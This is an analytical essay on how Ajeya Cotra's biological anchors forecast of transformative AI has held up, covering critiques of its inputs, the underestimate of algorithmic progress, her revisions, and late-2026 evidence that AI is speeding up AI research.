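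In the eight-hour example, suppose computing stops getting cheaper in 2025, algorithms keep improving at Cotra's rate, and budgets grow as before until they reach about $1 trillion in 2050, then grow by 3% a year. Developers can then afford the model in about 2065, 18 years later than with falling prices. The objection is therefore reasonable, but the date still depends on the computing requirement, which can't be worked out from a hardware trend alone. Alexander's reply in 2026 was similar. Every forecast assumes some background conditions, and Cotra's model is useful for calculating a date from them.

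Nostalgebraist also criticized the forecast of algorithmic progress, almost in passing, for relying on a single paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". A mistake in this part of the forecast could move the date earlier or later, whereas a stall in hardware would only move it later.

Some forecasters doubted more than the model's inputs. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* covers a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several of the quantities in Cotra's model. With their inputs, the model gave transformative AI a probability of about 35% by 2070, but their median direct estimate in a survey was 3.75%. Most of that gap must come from disagreement with other parts of the model, such as its compute requirements or the idea that enough compute leads to transformative AI.

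### Was the model too sure of itself?

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for hardware prices and algorithmic progress. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed. He had two more years of data than Cotra did.

In the eight-hour example, algorithmic halving times of 16 months, two and a half years and five years give dates of 2041, 2047 and 2054. Cotra's method uses only the middle one. Including all three would spread the probability in both directions without moving the middle much, and uncertainty about hardware prices and budgets would spread it further. Leaving out this uncertainty matters most for early dates, which were also the most important for Open Philanthropy's grants, because a very early arrival requires several rates to be high at once and fixed rates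 rule that out. Cotra partly accepted this, telling Filan that her own distribution was somewhat wider than the model's because the model itself might be wrong.

### Does doubt favour later dates?

Some people object more generally that probabilities for an event like this are meaningless and only hide the forecaster's ignorance. Nobody can check these probabilities against a track record, as they can a weather forecaster's. But people who make this objection often go on to assume that nothing unusual will happen for a long time, which Astral Codex Ten calls the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". An unreliable forecast can be too late as easily as too early, and a reader who rejects it still needs reasons for whatever they expect instead.

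Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that Cotra's model is worthless, and would use Laplace's rule if it were. The model and the rule both give transformative AI an 18% chance by 2036, so the sceptic's probability is also 18%. For 2050, the sceptic's doubt lowers the probability from about 50% to 40%. The sceptic can get close to zero only by using a fallback that is itself close to zero, like the superforecasters' 3.75%, and that is a confident forecast which needs its own defence. Even a sceptic who puts the chance at zero if the model is worthless would arrive at 9% by 2036, just below the 10% that Karnofsky gave in 2016.

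## How has the forecast held up, and what does Cotra expect now?

By early December 2026, transformative AI as Cotra defined it had not arrived, and it is too early to judge her 2052 median. But researchers have since measured several of the quantities she had estimated for the early 2020s. Algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed, and with the measured rates her method points to the early 2030s. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In October 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any human expert at work done remotely from a computer would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

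### The inputs against the record

The most detailed comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson extended Cotra's model with a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the development of better AI. Crox replaced Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's more recent figures. Astral Codex Ten also used the results to check Cotra's forecast, because most of Crox's criticisms applied to both models.

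In this comparison, effective compute grows because companies spend more, each dollar buys more FLOP, training runs last longer and algorithms improve. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and prices, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the length of training runs. Their large error was on algorithms, which they expected to improve by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI found a factor of 3.0. At the measured rate, the compute needed for a given result halves every seven or eight months, instead of every two to three years. Overall, effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 they had expected.

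GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the earlier example of a model with an eight-hour horizon needs about 10³⁵ with 2020 algorithms. That is a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* every year, the gap closes in 12 / log₁₀(*g*) years:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute, growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 3.6 times | 22 |
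| Only physical compute corrected | 4.6 times | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7 times | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the first row gives 2042, ten years before Cotra's median, mainly because growth in her model isn't constant. Spending rises very quickly until 2025 and much more slowly afterwards, so in the eight-hour example effective compute grows less than threefold a year on average. Algorithmic gains also shrink as they approach a ceiling. Her median also reflects the whole weighted set of anchors, including some far above 10³⁵ FLOP, and allows a 10% chance that none is high enough.

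The last row is only a rough guide, because the measured growth can't continue indefinitely either. Crox thought physical compute could keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training and about as much again on running the models. He therefore assumed some slowing from 2025 in his central scenario.

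Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress now look too low as well. She allowed a total gain of two orders of magnitude by 2100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, and more for the anchors that require the most compute. Six years of progress at 3.0 times a year is a gain of about 700-fold, or nearly three orders of magnitude. If progress on language models is a fair guide to progress on a transformative model, algorithms have already exceeded the gain she allowed by 2100 for the two anchors that require the least compute. Anyone who corrects the rate in her model also has to raise the ceilings, or the faster progress will stop almost at once.

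### Was it one wrong input?

Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that misjudging one parameter was enough to ruin an otherwise very good forecast. The arithmetic mostly supports him, since correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress removes nine of the ten years between the first and last rows of the table.

Cotra assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, but that explains only part of this error. Their halving time of 16 months means an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, which would have closed the gap in 18 years. The larger problem was that matching AlexNet had become an easy task by 2019. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and hard ones, which include frontier AI.

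Alexander also points out that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox made two changes to get that date. The first, faster growth in effective compute, moved full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. The second lowered the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with 2022 algorithms. Crox based this on his estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and on Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. The second change alone gave 2032, and the two together gave late 2028. Crox summarised his scenarios as pointing to about 2030, with a conservative date of 2035.

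About half of the shift comes from the corrected growth rates, and the rest comes from a judgment about how much research AI could already do. Crox called the second change more debatable. He also warned that algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical compute and may not simply multiply it.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader whose comment Astral Codex Ten reprinted, questioned another input, the comparisons between natural and human designs behind Cotra's estimate of model size. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of them had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Cotra's wide range for model size allowed for this, but didn't make its centre any better founded. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it. An error in this input affects the forecast less than an error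 in a growth rate, though. Overestimating the compute requirement tenfold delays the forecast date by about two years if effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, and by about one year if it grows 10.7 times.

One critic of Alexander's article rejected the idea that the forecast was a good model with a bad input. Multiplying several rough guesses works well when each is off by about a factor of two, because the errors partly cancel, but it fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality. The critic thought the evolution anchor, with its vast population of nematodes, suggested that the anchors had no such connection. Alexander had already argued that the high and low anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. This shows that the evolution anchor had little effect on the median, but not that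 the remaining anchor is right, which nobody will know before transformative AI exists.

The same critic thought Yudkowsky had been right about new methods. Since 2024, developers have made large gains by using more test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on an answer. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier GPT generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A forecast based only on training compute leaves out these gains. Alexander considers the change too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude, and another reader argued that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander does credit Yudkowsky with a broader argument, that AI would arrive before the 2050s either because deep learning produced results quickly, as it has so far, or because somebody found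 something better.

Another suggestion, close to Yudkowsky's early suspicion, is that Cotra began with a date in mind. On this account, if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the answer near 2050, without intending to deceive. She had little evidence on algorithms to choose from, but the model left her plenty of freedom elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each parameter to the value he thought correct, and getting a median of around 2030. He says that working with the model changed his intuitions and not the reverse. His result shows that the model's structure didn't force a date in the 2050s, but it doesn't explain why Cotra chose her values.

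### The 2022 revision

Two years after finishing most of the draft, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had previously put the probability by 2036 at 15%, slightly below the model's estimate. Her odds for 2036 therefore rose from 0.18 to 0.54, which implies that she considered what she had learned about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

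Her most important reason was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of machine learning researchers and engineers. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If human developers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, for example, AI that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

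The lower bar also made short training horizons more plausible. Cotra still saw little evidence that a modest amount of training compute could teach models to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, but a model that speeds up AI research might not need that ability. It could work mostly on tasks close to its training data, and there is a great deal of code to train on. She therefore gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling a language model to roughly the size of a brain, with an effective horizon of about one second, would be enough.

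She also found that her starting price for computing was too high. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many FLOP as she had assumed, although her rate of price decline was about right. This mistake was separate from the one about algorithms, and correcting it moves the date in the eight-hour example by just under three years. Cotra also expected commercial success to attract more investment in research, which would speed up progress in both hardware and algorithms. She noted that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some benchmark scores had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

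Some evidence pointed toward later dates. Companies had been slower to build valuable products on language models than Cotra expected. In 2022, researchers also published the Chinchilla scaling result, which showed that for the most efficient training, data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, not to their 0.8th power. Cotra took this as a reason for later dates, since her method estimates the model's size from the brain and then calculates how much data it needs. A reader objected that discovering a more efficient way to train can't make AI harder to build, because developers could keep using the old one. The objection seems right if the goal is to reach a given performance with the least compute. Cotra's conclusion follows only if the model has to be brain-sized and well trained for that size.

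None of these changes directly corrected the rate of algorithmic progress, although a reader asked Cotra about it and cited more recent data suggesting a doubling every year. Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgment. She might revise her forecast too slowly because a large change could make her earlier work look unreasonable. Most people around her also already believed in short timelines, and she had constantly heard that hers were too long.

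### Testing her on shorter forecasts

Cotra has since made forecasts that can be tested directly within a year or so. In December 2024 she predicted how AI would do by the end of 2025. She overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her prediction. She badly underestimated revenue, expecting a combined annualised total of about $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when it reached $30.5 billion. Part of that miss may come from a 2024 baseline that was too low.

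On 14 January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year. One was for the METR time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest time horizon, at almost five hours on software tasks. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

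The effective horizon length in Cotra's 2020 model concerns how long a model waits for feedback during training, so it differs from METR's time horizon despite the similar name. Astral Codex Ten argues that METR's results rule out her shortest horizons, because AI already does most tasks that take people seconds. That follows only if models trained on short problems can't handle long ones, and Cotra had given reasons to think they might be able to.

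Her forecast looked too low in less than two months. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published in March, Cotra (2026) raised her expectation for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR's range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the test had few long tasks left that could separate good models from better ones. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had, at least some of the time, solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours.

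She also doubted that the measure would keep its meaning. A project that takes one person a month can often be usefully divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, AI agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of almost any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra expected this to work surprisingly often but not always, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. By 20 November, METR was also reporting trouble with measurement, in a study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) of the fast-growing abilities that matter for AI research.

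In January she also forecast that annualised revenue for the three companies would reach $110 billion in December, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She expected a score of about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

Cotra overestimated AI's progress on benchmarks in 2025 and underestimated how useful it would be in practice. She pointed out that the conventional wisdom is that people make the opposite mistakes. In 2026, however, AI's time horizon on METR's tasks grew much faster than she had forecast. So she doesn't appear to consistently overestimate or underestimate progress on benchmarks.

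### What she expects after November 2026

Early in November, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration and found no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing.

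Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches the "dramatic acceleration" threshold when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said it might reach this threshold imminently. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says she thinks it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional claim, not a new median forecast, but it describes a far more abrupt future than her 2020 model did.

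The main open question is whether the acceleration will compound. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated strongly towards earlier full automation of AI research, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had realised and was also improving faster. He updated only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate, since that depends on whether better AI improves its successors enough even without more compute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

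In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be nearly fully automated by the end of 2026. Her test was whether the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and see its progress slow by less than 25%. In March she kept the figure at 10%, and thought full automation was much more likely over the following three to five years.

Cotra thought that even predicting the full automation of software engineering by December required an aggressive reading of the evidence. AI research also takes judgment and creativity, at which AI systems still seemed worse than human researchers. But for the first time she saw no solid trend that ruled out full automation soon.

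With less than four weeks of the year left, the event looks very unlikely. Even after bringing their dates forward, Lifland and colleagues expect a similar milestone in 2027, and Anthropic's pace can double while people still do essential work. If the event doesn't happen, Cotra's 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, which is close to perfect.
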